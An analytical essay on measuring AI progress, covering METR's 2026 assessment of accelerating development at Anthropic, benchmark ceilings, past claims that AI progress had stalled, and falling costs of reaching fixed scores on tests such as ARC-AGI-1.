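METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and found that progress had accelerated. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR listed what it had access to, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff surveys and about 15 interviews, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

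METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

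A ceiling is unlikely to explain this result, because an index tends to understate recent gains as its benchmarks saturate. The true acceleration could be larger. Mathematics may be an example. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast reports that METR has observed little acceleration in AI's mathematics scores, even as AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nearly saturated tests would produce that pattern, but so would tests that never measured research ability.

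The more serious objections concern the models and the period that METR compared.

**Unreleased models.** Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. If you look only at public models, thezvi concedes, you can argue that the pace never changed apart from a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview. In thezvi's view, the internal models rule out that reading, but outsiders cannot test them.

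According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the gain to a one-off jump in ability, which usually follows a much larger training run like the one that produced Mythos. Allowing for the jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On an index that had been rising 14 points a year, a pace of 1.9 times means a gain of 26.6 points in a year. Ord's reading would divide that into 19.6 points of steady progress and a jump of 7. A steeper trend would continue, while a jump does not repeat until the next large increase in training, but one year of data is too short to choose between the two readings with confidence.

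The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that was redacted, and that the test scores were the part left public. If so, Ord's point weakens the public case more than METR's full case, though outsiders can't check how much stronger the full case is.

METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. If a typical pace for that period was 20% faster, the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also found a smaller speed-up when it compared Anthropic with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

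The public frontier fits this explanation fairly well. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the ECI record rose by about 19 points a year, roughly 1.3 times the rate in the year before GPT-5, although the latest values come from newer editions of the index. Progress has probably sped up less across the industry than at Anthropic.

METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks and without certain models, and nearly every version gave a figure of about two. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it with public data, but ended up convinced. These checks make a statistical accident less likely. They can't address METR's other caveat, that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, because every version of the analysis has that limitation.

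### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and METR said they did.

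Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but it is also the reason one would expect from a company about to go public.

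KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. METR also contradicted Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." This independence is a reason to take METR's judgement seriously, but the figure of about two is still expert testimony, while the AECI estimate of 1.9 is a measurement that readers can at least partly examine.

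The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check from outside. METR attributes about 80% of it, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This dispute is about why the line became steeper, so even perfect benchmarks would not settle it.

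### Slower gains on real work

Naam mainly argues that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using data the companies published about their own researchers' tasks. Extrapolating METR's horizons from ECI scores gives roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the gap is widening.

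Naam's complaint is separate from the problem of ceilings. A ceiling hides progress by leaving a test no room to register it, whereas Naam argues that tests record progress on tidy, easily graded tasks that doesn't carry over to messy ones. Both problems can exist at once. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of their four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, far below any ceiling, so slow growth on such tasks would reflect the models' real performance.

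Naam's comparison also doesn't show that progress on real work slowed down. He compares the growth of OpenAI's horizon with a forecast, but showing a slowdown would require comparing it with earlier growth. OpenAI's figures cover less than a year, and the company changed its method between its September and November publications.

How fast progress looks also depends on the chosen success rate. A METR-style curve fitted to OpenAI's success rates gives a 50% horizon that more than doubled between March and October, but an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used to fit it, but they agree with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon grew slowly.

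A ceiling can still affect estimates like Naam's. Some tasks researchers give to AI are ambiguous or impossible, and these cap the success rate as faulty benchmark items do. If one task in ten were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be only about a third of its true length on the October curve, but about half on the steeper March curve. True growth from 13 to 16 minutes would then look like a slight fall, so even a constant share of impossible tasks could hide some progress. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

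## Past claims that AI progress had stalled, checked against harder tests

Analysts have taken flattening benchmark scores as signs that AI progress had stalled, and later results have settled some of the disputes. Four cases are documented well enough to compare the original claim with results on harder tests.

### Image and language benchmarks before 2022

In 2021 Stanford University's annual AI Index reported that gains on computer-vision benchmarks were flattening and that language models were outpacing the available tests of question answering and language understanding. The best-known tests at the time were ImageNet (sorting photographs into 1,000 categories), SQuAD (answering questions about a short passage) and GLUE (a collection of language tasks). By 2019 models had passed the human baseline on SQuAD and GLUE.

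Harder versions of the benchmarks soon separated the models again. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a strong system's score fell from 86% on the original to 66% on the new version. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, came out in 2019. The language model BERT scored about 70 on it, against about 90 for people, and a Microsoft model passed the human score in January 2021. For ImageNet, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs in 2019 by repeating the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, but gains on the old photographs came with larger gains on the new ones. Much of the apparent slowdown in vision therefore came from the test.

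In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied record scores on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. Only 654 had enough results to classify, meaning at least five over at least a year. Some of these use several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. A clustering algorithm put 460 curves (43%) in a group that rose steadily, 378 (35%) in one that rose early and then flattened, and 241 (22%) in one that stayed nearly flat and then jumped. ImageNet is the paper's example of steady growth, although the AI Index had described vision as flattening.

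Ott and colleagues give three possible causes of a flat curve: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached its ceiling. Their clustering doesn't distinguish these causes, because a curve counts as flat when it comes close to its own best result, whether that is 60% or 99%. They also estimate that their source, the website Papers With Code, held only about a third of all record results. A curve with missing results can look flat even if the best score was rising.

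### The year after GPT-4

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". GPT-4 came out a year later, and Marcus himself describes it as vastly better than GPT-3. In April 2024, *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (Marcus, 2024) reported huge jumps in MMLU scores from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly any gain in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the latest GPT-4 Turbo.

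Marcus himself raised the objection that a model scoring 85% can't gain another 30 points, a limit statisticians call restriction of range. He guessed that MMLU's practical ceiling might be 95%, close to the 94% later estimated from curve fits, but he thought models had not reached it.

The arithmetic supports him. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and Anthropic reported 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus a year later. If the ceiling was 94%, a model one logit better than GPT-4 would have scored about 91%, and Claude 3 Opus was 0.06 logits better. MMLU was near its limit, but it still had enough room to show a large improvement.

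He then chose a test with more room for improvement, Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The developer Lech Mazur had given models 267 of the puzzles. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2%, Claude 3 Opus 27.3% and GPT-4 Turbo 31.0%. As on MMLU, Marcus saw a big gain up to GPT-4 and a modest one afterwards, but this time a ceiling could not explain the smaller gain.

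The pattern held through the summer of 2024. In September, five months after Marcus's post, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first large reasoning model. The table gives the scores that *nyt-connections* reports for a larger set of 436 puzzles and for a harder version that Mazur made in February 2025.

| Model | Original puzzles | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 24.8% | 19.2% |
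| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.3% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 26.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 26.5% | 17.8% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 87.1% | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 90.7% | 70.8% |

The gain from GPT-4 Turbo to o1-preview was about 2.8 logits, larger than the 2.3 from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo. Both figures are rough because Mazur gives partial credit. Memorised solutions don't explain the jump, since o1 scored 70.2% on the newest 100 puzzles of the harder version, almost the same as on the whole set. Connections had stagnated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition until September, when a change in how developers built models ended the stagnation.

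Broader measures also barely moved. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, which took the record from it in February 2024, scores 126.5. The gap was 1.1 points in an earlier edition of the index, which is still small compared with the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models averaged from 2023 to early 2025. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. No later model has held it for more than 98 days, and the median is about seven weeks. METR's time horizons for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are also almost identical, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes.

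The index alone would be weak evidence. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so if its true value was near the bottom of that range, the record rose by an ordinary year's worth. GPT-4 was also about 3 points above the line that Epoch AI fits to the non-reasoning records, while Claude 3 Opus was about 2.6 points below it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was back on the line in September 2024. One could therefore say that an unusually good model arrived early and the trend then caught up. But the line was fitted to these same models, so it can't show that their pace was normal.

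While the record score did not change, Anthropic's best model gained 7 points between July 2023 and February 2024, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model gained 9 between July 2023 and April 2024. Most of the five to seven models that Marcus saw converging on GPT-4's level had reached it by improving quickly, though he took the convergence as a sign of a limit.

Marcus's post is the best example of a claim of stalled progress that held up. He was right that the frontier had hardly moved in 13 months, and he checked his claim on a test on which scores still had room to rise. His suggestion that AI might finally be approaching a wall did not hold up. By September, o1-preview was more than 9 index points above Claude 3 Opus, and Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress to April 2024, the month of his post. Lewis cautions that researchers choose benchmarks in response to the models they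 have, so some of that acceleration may come from the choice of tests.

### The scaling reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the dispute shifted from test scores to training. Developers had long improved their models by scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus announced that the gains from scaling were running out. He quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said the industry kept adding computer chips at the same rate but was "not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". He also quoted Amir Efrati, an editor at the technology publication The Information, who wrote that OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model showed that improvements in the GPT series were slowing.

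According to Mind Matters (2024), Marcus added the heads of Microsoft and Google to his list in December, writing that Satya Nadella had publicly acknowledged diminishing returns and that Sundar Pichai had said gains were getting harder to achieve.

Diminishing returns were part of the theory of scaling from the start. A commenter writing as gwern on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024) pointed out that researchers had measured them and used the resulting power laws to plan their models. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error by a fifth. The error falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64 and 0.51. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and removes less error, even though the power law holds exactly.

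A claim that scaling had hit a limit therefore needs evidence that errors were falling more slowly than the scaling law predicted. None of the remarks Marcus collected included this comparison. The speakers had better access to unreleased models than the public did, but outsiders could not check what they had seen. Benchmark ceilings have little bearing on this dispute, because the people involved were not citing benchmark scores.

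Scores became available when OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, 11.4 points above the original GPT-4, released almost two years earlier. That is a gain of 5.8 points a year, about the usual pace for non-reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above their trend line. Non-reasoning models were improving slowly, but the index shows no further slowing by the time of GPT-4.5.

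GPT-4.5 never held the record, because o1 had scored 142.7 ten weeks earlier. Epoch AI lists several changes that arrived at about the same time as reasoning models: developers used more computing power while models were answering, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and trained models to write out their reasoning. Developers were still scaling, but in different parts of the process.

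It is hard to tell whether the older method would have stopped producing gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a coding model released in April 2025, scored 137.5, no higher than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning series ends there. The slowdown the insiders described may have been real, and it may have prompted the switch to other methods.

The reports of a stall were a poor guide to AI as a whole, at least in mathematics and programming, the subjects behind the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April 2026 study. A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, continued along a straight line. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of earlier results, too little to detect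 most changes of pace. None of these results settles Marcus's older argument that scaling alone would not stop models from inventing facts, because that argument is about what scaling can achieve, not how fast scores rise.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2025

In 2025, an analyst on an online forum claimed that AI progress had stalled. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, were beginning to flatten at the time. The analyst fitted S-shaped curves to the scores in four rankings, estimating from the data where each curve would level off. All four levelled off below 80%.

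The analyst had hoped to estimate the share of tasks that no model could solve. A share above 20% seemed far too high, and someone replied that the benchmark's error rate was 5% to 10%, so the analyst concluded that the models were probably improving more slowly.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted higher SWE-bench scores for mid-2025 than models achieved. One of its authors later said that progress had been somewhat slower than predicted, but not dramatically so. Progress can fall short of a forecast even while models improve at their usual pace.

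The record passed the fitted limits within months, reaching 80.9% by early 2026. The analyst was right that a ceiling below 80% was implausible, since OpenAI's audit suggests a ceiling of around 90%. But the analyst wrongly treated the fitted limit as a fact that needed explaining, when the fit was too fragile to establish it.

A simplified case shows how fragile such fits are. Take three scores at equal intervals and let y be 1 divided by each score. Only one ceiling allows an S-curve to pass through all three:

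1/ceiling = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

If the first two scores are 50% and 68%, the ceiling depends on the third as follows.

| Third score | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| 75% | 78% |
| 77% | 82% |
| 79% | 88% |
| 81% | 96% |

A six-point change in the last score moves the fitted ceiling by 18 points. On a 500-problem test, chance alone typically moves a score in the high 70s by about 2 points, and a delayed release can lower the record score on a given date by more than that. Real fits use more scores, but the latest few still largely determine the ceiling.

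The analyst also proposed a better check. If models improve steadily on the logarithm of task length, and a benchmark's task lengths follow a bell curve on the same scale, the score should rise along a symmetric S-curve. A slowdown would stretch the upper half, so one could fit the curve to the early scores and see whether the later ones fall behind. The analyst expected a weak signal and suggested combining several benchmarks. Faulty tasks would still distort the result, because they also stretch the upper half when the fit assumes that a score of 100% is possible.

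Scores on harder tests of the same skill rose much faster. The record on SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 0.32 logits a month, compared with 0.06 on SWE-bench Verified in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and the two periods differ, so the true ratio between the rates could be well below five. Epoch AI's general index also kept rising at its usual rate over that winter.

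Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen to nearly 100% within a year. This is hard to reconcile with the 80.9% record that OpenAI reported in early 2026, unless the Index measured scores relative to a human baseline. A raw score near 100% would be suspicious, because models are very unlikely to pass some of the benchmark's flawed problems unless they have memorized the solutions.

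A high score is also weak evidence of how useful the code is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of the software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected many of them. METR adds that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and it advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. The claim that progress had stalled was wrong about the pace of improvement on the test, but the later rise in scores overstated the practical gain.

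Another forecaster's views show how quickly such judgements can change. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered its odds of very fast progress, partly because 2025 had not brought any. In 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from Redwood, raised its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little below 30%. The forecaster had never claimed that progress had stalled, and both updates were reasonable responses to the evidence at the time.

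### Doubts raised in 2026

An analyst could check the range in which Epoch AI expects the next record-setting model to score before calling the ECI's pause in mid-2026 a stall. The range accounts for both uncertainty in the trend and the usual scatter around it. For late July it was about 160 to 169, so the record of 162.5 was low but not unusual. The record would not have fallen below the range until mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra had ended the pause by then.

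This check is slow to detect a stall. The range for non-reasoning models is about 12 points wide in 2023 and early 2024, and Claude 3 Opus's score of 126.5 stays within it until August 2024. Even the year after GPT-4, the clearest plateau in the index, would not have counted as a stall.

Naam's complaint about slow gains on OpenAI's research tasks is the closest thing from 2026 to a testable claim that AI progress has stalled. Scores on those tasks are far below any ceiling, as scores on Connections were in 2024, so he may well be right that gains have been slow, but it is too early to know whether they will stay slow.

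### How much four cases can prove

In each episode the critics had accurate numbers, or at least plausible reports, but they wrongly inferred a lasting limit from a flat stretch. Flat stretches are routine, since benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. It is also hard to tell from flat scores when they will rise again. No one could have predicted from the Connections scores in the summer of 2024 that the next model would triple them.

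Saturated tests explain most of the flattening on GLUE and SQuAD, and much of it on SWE-bench Verified and ImageNet. They explain little of the apparent slowdown in the year after GPT-4 and almost none of the slowdown reported in late 2024. Someone who dismissed Marcus's April post as a ceiling effect would have been right that progress would continue but wrong about the evidence.

Four cases are also too few to show that claims of stalled AI progress generally fail. Suppose all four claims had failed completely and were a random, independent sample. If only 47% of all such claims fail, all four would still fail about one time in twenty.

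The sample is even weaker than that because Marcus made the claims in two of the episodes, and the same family of reasoning models overturned both. People are also more likely to remember prominent claims that proved wrong than correct warnings about minor techniques that were later abandoned.

The data from Ott and colleagues are less selective because they include benchmarks regardless of what happened to them. Of the 619 curves that had a long flat stretch, 241 (39%) jumped later, and 378 had not done so when the data ended. Many of those benchmarks had reached their ceilings or lost researchers' interest, so these figures don't give the odds that progress in AI as a whole will pick up after a stall.

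A better estimate of the odds that a claimed stall is real would require a list of such claims, compiled when people made them. Each claim would have to name a measure and a date, and a new record on that measure by that date would prove the claim wrong. Marcus's April 2024 post named two measures but gave no date.

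## The falling cost of reaching a fixed score

Claims that AI progress has stalled usually rest on the best score so far. Analysts can instead choose a score and track the least money or computing power any system needs to reach it. In October and November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and three Google models all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Although their scores are tied, analysts can still compare what the models cost to run.

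### Why a ceiling above the score has no effect

For a chosen score S*, the measure is

cost(t) = the lowest cost of any system that had scored at least S* by date t

yearly factor = (first cost / last cost)^(1/years between them)

A system counts as soon as it reaches S*, no matter how far beyond that it could go. The best score can therefore stay at the ceiling for years while cost(t) keeps falling.

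Faulty items don't change this. If every model fails a share e of the items, the S-curve gives the capability needed for the chosen score as

C* = D + (1/α) · ln(S*/(1 − e − S*))

This formula does not depend on the date, so faulty items raise the capability needed for a fixed score by the same amount for models of every year. If 10% of the items are faulty, a score of 50% takes 0.22 logits more capability than it would on a sound test.

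The chosen score has to be well below the ceiling. With the same faulty items, a score of 88% takes 1.8 logits more ability than on a sound test, and no model can reach 90%. Luck also matters more near the top. On a 100-item test, a model with a true success rate of 97% has a 42% chance of scoring at least 98%. If several cheap models take the test, one will probably reach 98% before any has a true success rate that high.

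### Matching AlexNet

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet greatly improved the recognition of objects in photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computing power needed to train a network from scratch to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every two years, implies a separate 11-fold gain from hardware over the same period. If the price of computing fell at that rate, the two gains together cut the cost of matching AlexNet about 480-fold.

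The measured gain depends on how efficient the first system was. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the images, and it reached 79.1% accuracy, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses. It had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes. If the developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computing power needed for a fixed result on ImageNet halved every 9 months. Their 95% confidence interval is 4 to 25 months, so their estimate is compatible with the earlier result.

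### ARC-AGI-1, from $27 a puzzle to 52 cents

The best-known case for language models starts with ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which reports a December 2024 test of a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. In the cheaper of two settings, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, used about 335,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per puzzle, and scored 75.7%. In the expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, used 57 million tokens per puzzle, and scored 87.5%. ARC Prize now puts the cost at about $27 a puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the expensive one. It had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve them.

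Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 a puzzle, according to the 2025 online forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)*. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52, a result that ARC Prize verified and thezvi reported.

The cost of reaching the lower score fell 52-fold in 14 months, from $27 to $0.52, or about 29-fold a year. The cost of reaching the higher score fell nearly 8,800-fold, from $4,560 to $0.52, or about 2,400-fold a year. Both rates come from the same puzzles, starting model and two dates.

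Both starting costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the o3 preview, and ARC Prize reports that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize therefore multiplied the preview's tokens by the price of a related product, and it has changed that product twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, which works out at $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro. Its estimate for the expensive setting rose from about $3,000 a puzzle to possibly $30,000, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025, it switched to the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens.

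The table applies each price to the preview's token counts and measures the fall to Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle at 75.7% | Yearly factor | Cost per puzzle at 87.5% | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | 23 | $3,420 | 1,900 |
| $600 (March 2025) | $201 | 165 | $34,200 | 13,500 |
| $80 (December 2025) | $27 | 29 | $4,560 | 2,400 |

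One line of the foundation's page still seems to use the March price. It lists $66,772 for the cheaper setting on the 400 public puzzles, or about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, the same run would cost about $8,900.

The cost of scoring 87.5% fell so fast largely because the first run was so expensive. It used about 172 times as much computing power as the cheaper setting to gain 12 percentage points. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article, compares the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro with the roughly $4,500 a puzzle of a year earlier and calls the gain in computational efficiency "stark". Some of that gain came from no longer making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle.

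The o3 preview may not have been the cheapest way to reach 75%. In the same month, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its competition scored 81% on its fully private puzzles, but it gave no cost for the ensemble. In a later contest, entries could spend at most $50 on 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. If the ensemble cost as much as six such entries, about $2.50 a puzzle, the fall to $0.52 was less than fivefold, or about fourfold a year. The estimate depends more on whether an analyst counts systems built only for these puzzles than on any of the price changes.

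The test conditions also changed between the two dates. ARC Prize's verified scores for later models come from semi-private puzzles too, but they are usually for a released model at a chosen level of reasoning effort, without pooling hundreds of attempts. The choice of puzzles also affects the score, since the cheaper o3 setting scored 82.8% on the public puzzles, 7 points higher than on the semi-private ones. A price history built from ARC Prize's leaderboard would omit the expensive run, because the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

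Even a clean comparison of prices at a fixed score leaves out some progress. In these figures, the price of a 75% score did not fall between November 2025 and February 2026, but the score available for roughly 50 cents rose from 75% to 98%, a gain of 2.8 logits. The recorded price may also be too high, because Gemini 3.1 Pro might have reached 75% at a lower price with less reasoning.

### Broader estimates

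Other researchers have measured prices across many models and several benchmarks. Epoch AI matched prices to scores on six benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the price of a completed task, adjusted for quality. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), by contrast, tracked list prices by market tier without holding any score fixed.

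| Study | Held fixed | Cost | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on a benchmark | Price per token | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (median), range 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a benchmark | Cost of running the benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Estimated quality | Price per completed task | April 2025 to July 2026 | None detectable |
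| Du | Market tier | Price per token | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier) |

Du's rates are low because buyers in each tier got better models every year. Flagship model prices had almost no trend, since reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

The difference between 50-fold and 5- to 10-fold is harder to explain. For each score, Epoch AI listed every model that reached it at a lower price than all earlier ones, then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their prices. The price of GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. That is a 26-fold fall per year, but the fitted line gives 40-fold per year because it starts above the first price and ends below the last one. The fastest rate, about 900-fold per year, is for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark and is based on only four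 prices. They fell 62-fold over seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and nobody knows whether that pace could have continued for a full year.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimate. They counted all the tokens a model used on the benchmark, studied a later period, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Counting tokens matters because newer models tend to write more before they answer. When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, it charged the same discounted token price as for the previous version, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task was about 40% higher, mainly because the model wrote 30% more. Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by leaving out reasoning models. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the full cost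 fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold. That twofold difference is too small to explain most of the gap with Gundlach and colleagues.

The later period that Gundlach and colleagues studied is also a weak explanation for their lower rate. Epoch AI's fastest falls began after January 2024, and its median rate rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it used only data from then on. The periods of the two studies also overlap by almost a year. Most of the difference between Epoch AI's 200-fold and the 5- to 10-fold of Gundlach and colleagues probably comes from the method, though someone comparing the two figures would see a collapse in the rate of progress.

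The method of Gundlach and colleagues is a single regression across all scores on a benchmark:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

β₂ is the yearly change in the cost of a given score. They fitted it to models that offered either a better score or a lower cost than every earlier model. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on OTIS Mock AIME, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. Including models that were not the best value at any score cut the rates by almost half.

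Zhu used a hedonic regression, which price statisticians use to estimate what a product of constant quality would have cost at different dates. Zhu calculated the price per task by multiplying a model's posted price by the number of tokens it writes on a fixed set of evaluations. The pooled index rose by 0.31 a year, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. All twelve of the study's per-task intervals include zero.

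Zhu explains that the token counts are the main reason. They all date from July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month, so 66% of the observations use a count measured later. The study is therefore not evidence that costs stopped falling in 2025, a question that is hard to answer without token counts recorded at the time.

### How much comes from better software

A falling price can reflect cheaper hardware or thinner profits as well as better models. To isolate the effect of better models, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because any company can run them, and divided out a 30% yearly fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year on both GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the GPQA figure of 3.2-fold and notes that it is close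 to estimates of how quickly training has become more efficient, though the interval for the GPQA figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

Ho and colleagues estimated the training side for language models. They held a capability value from their composite index fixed, instead of a score on one benchmark, and assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of the computing power F used in training:

C = k · ln F + b

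Here k is the gain from more computing power and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, since models in each family have the same training methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

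The uncertainty is large because k appears in the exponent. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives an estimate of 20-fold, and LLaMA 2 alone gives 4-fold. The confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. They also had to assume that k is the same for small and very large training runs.

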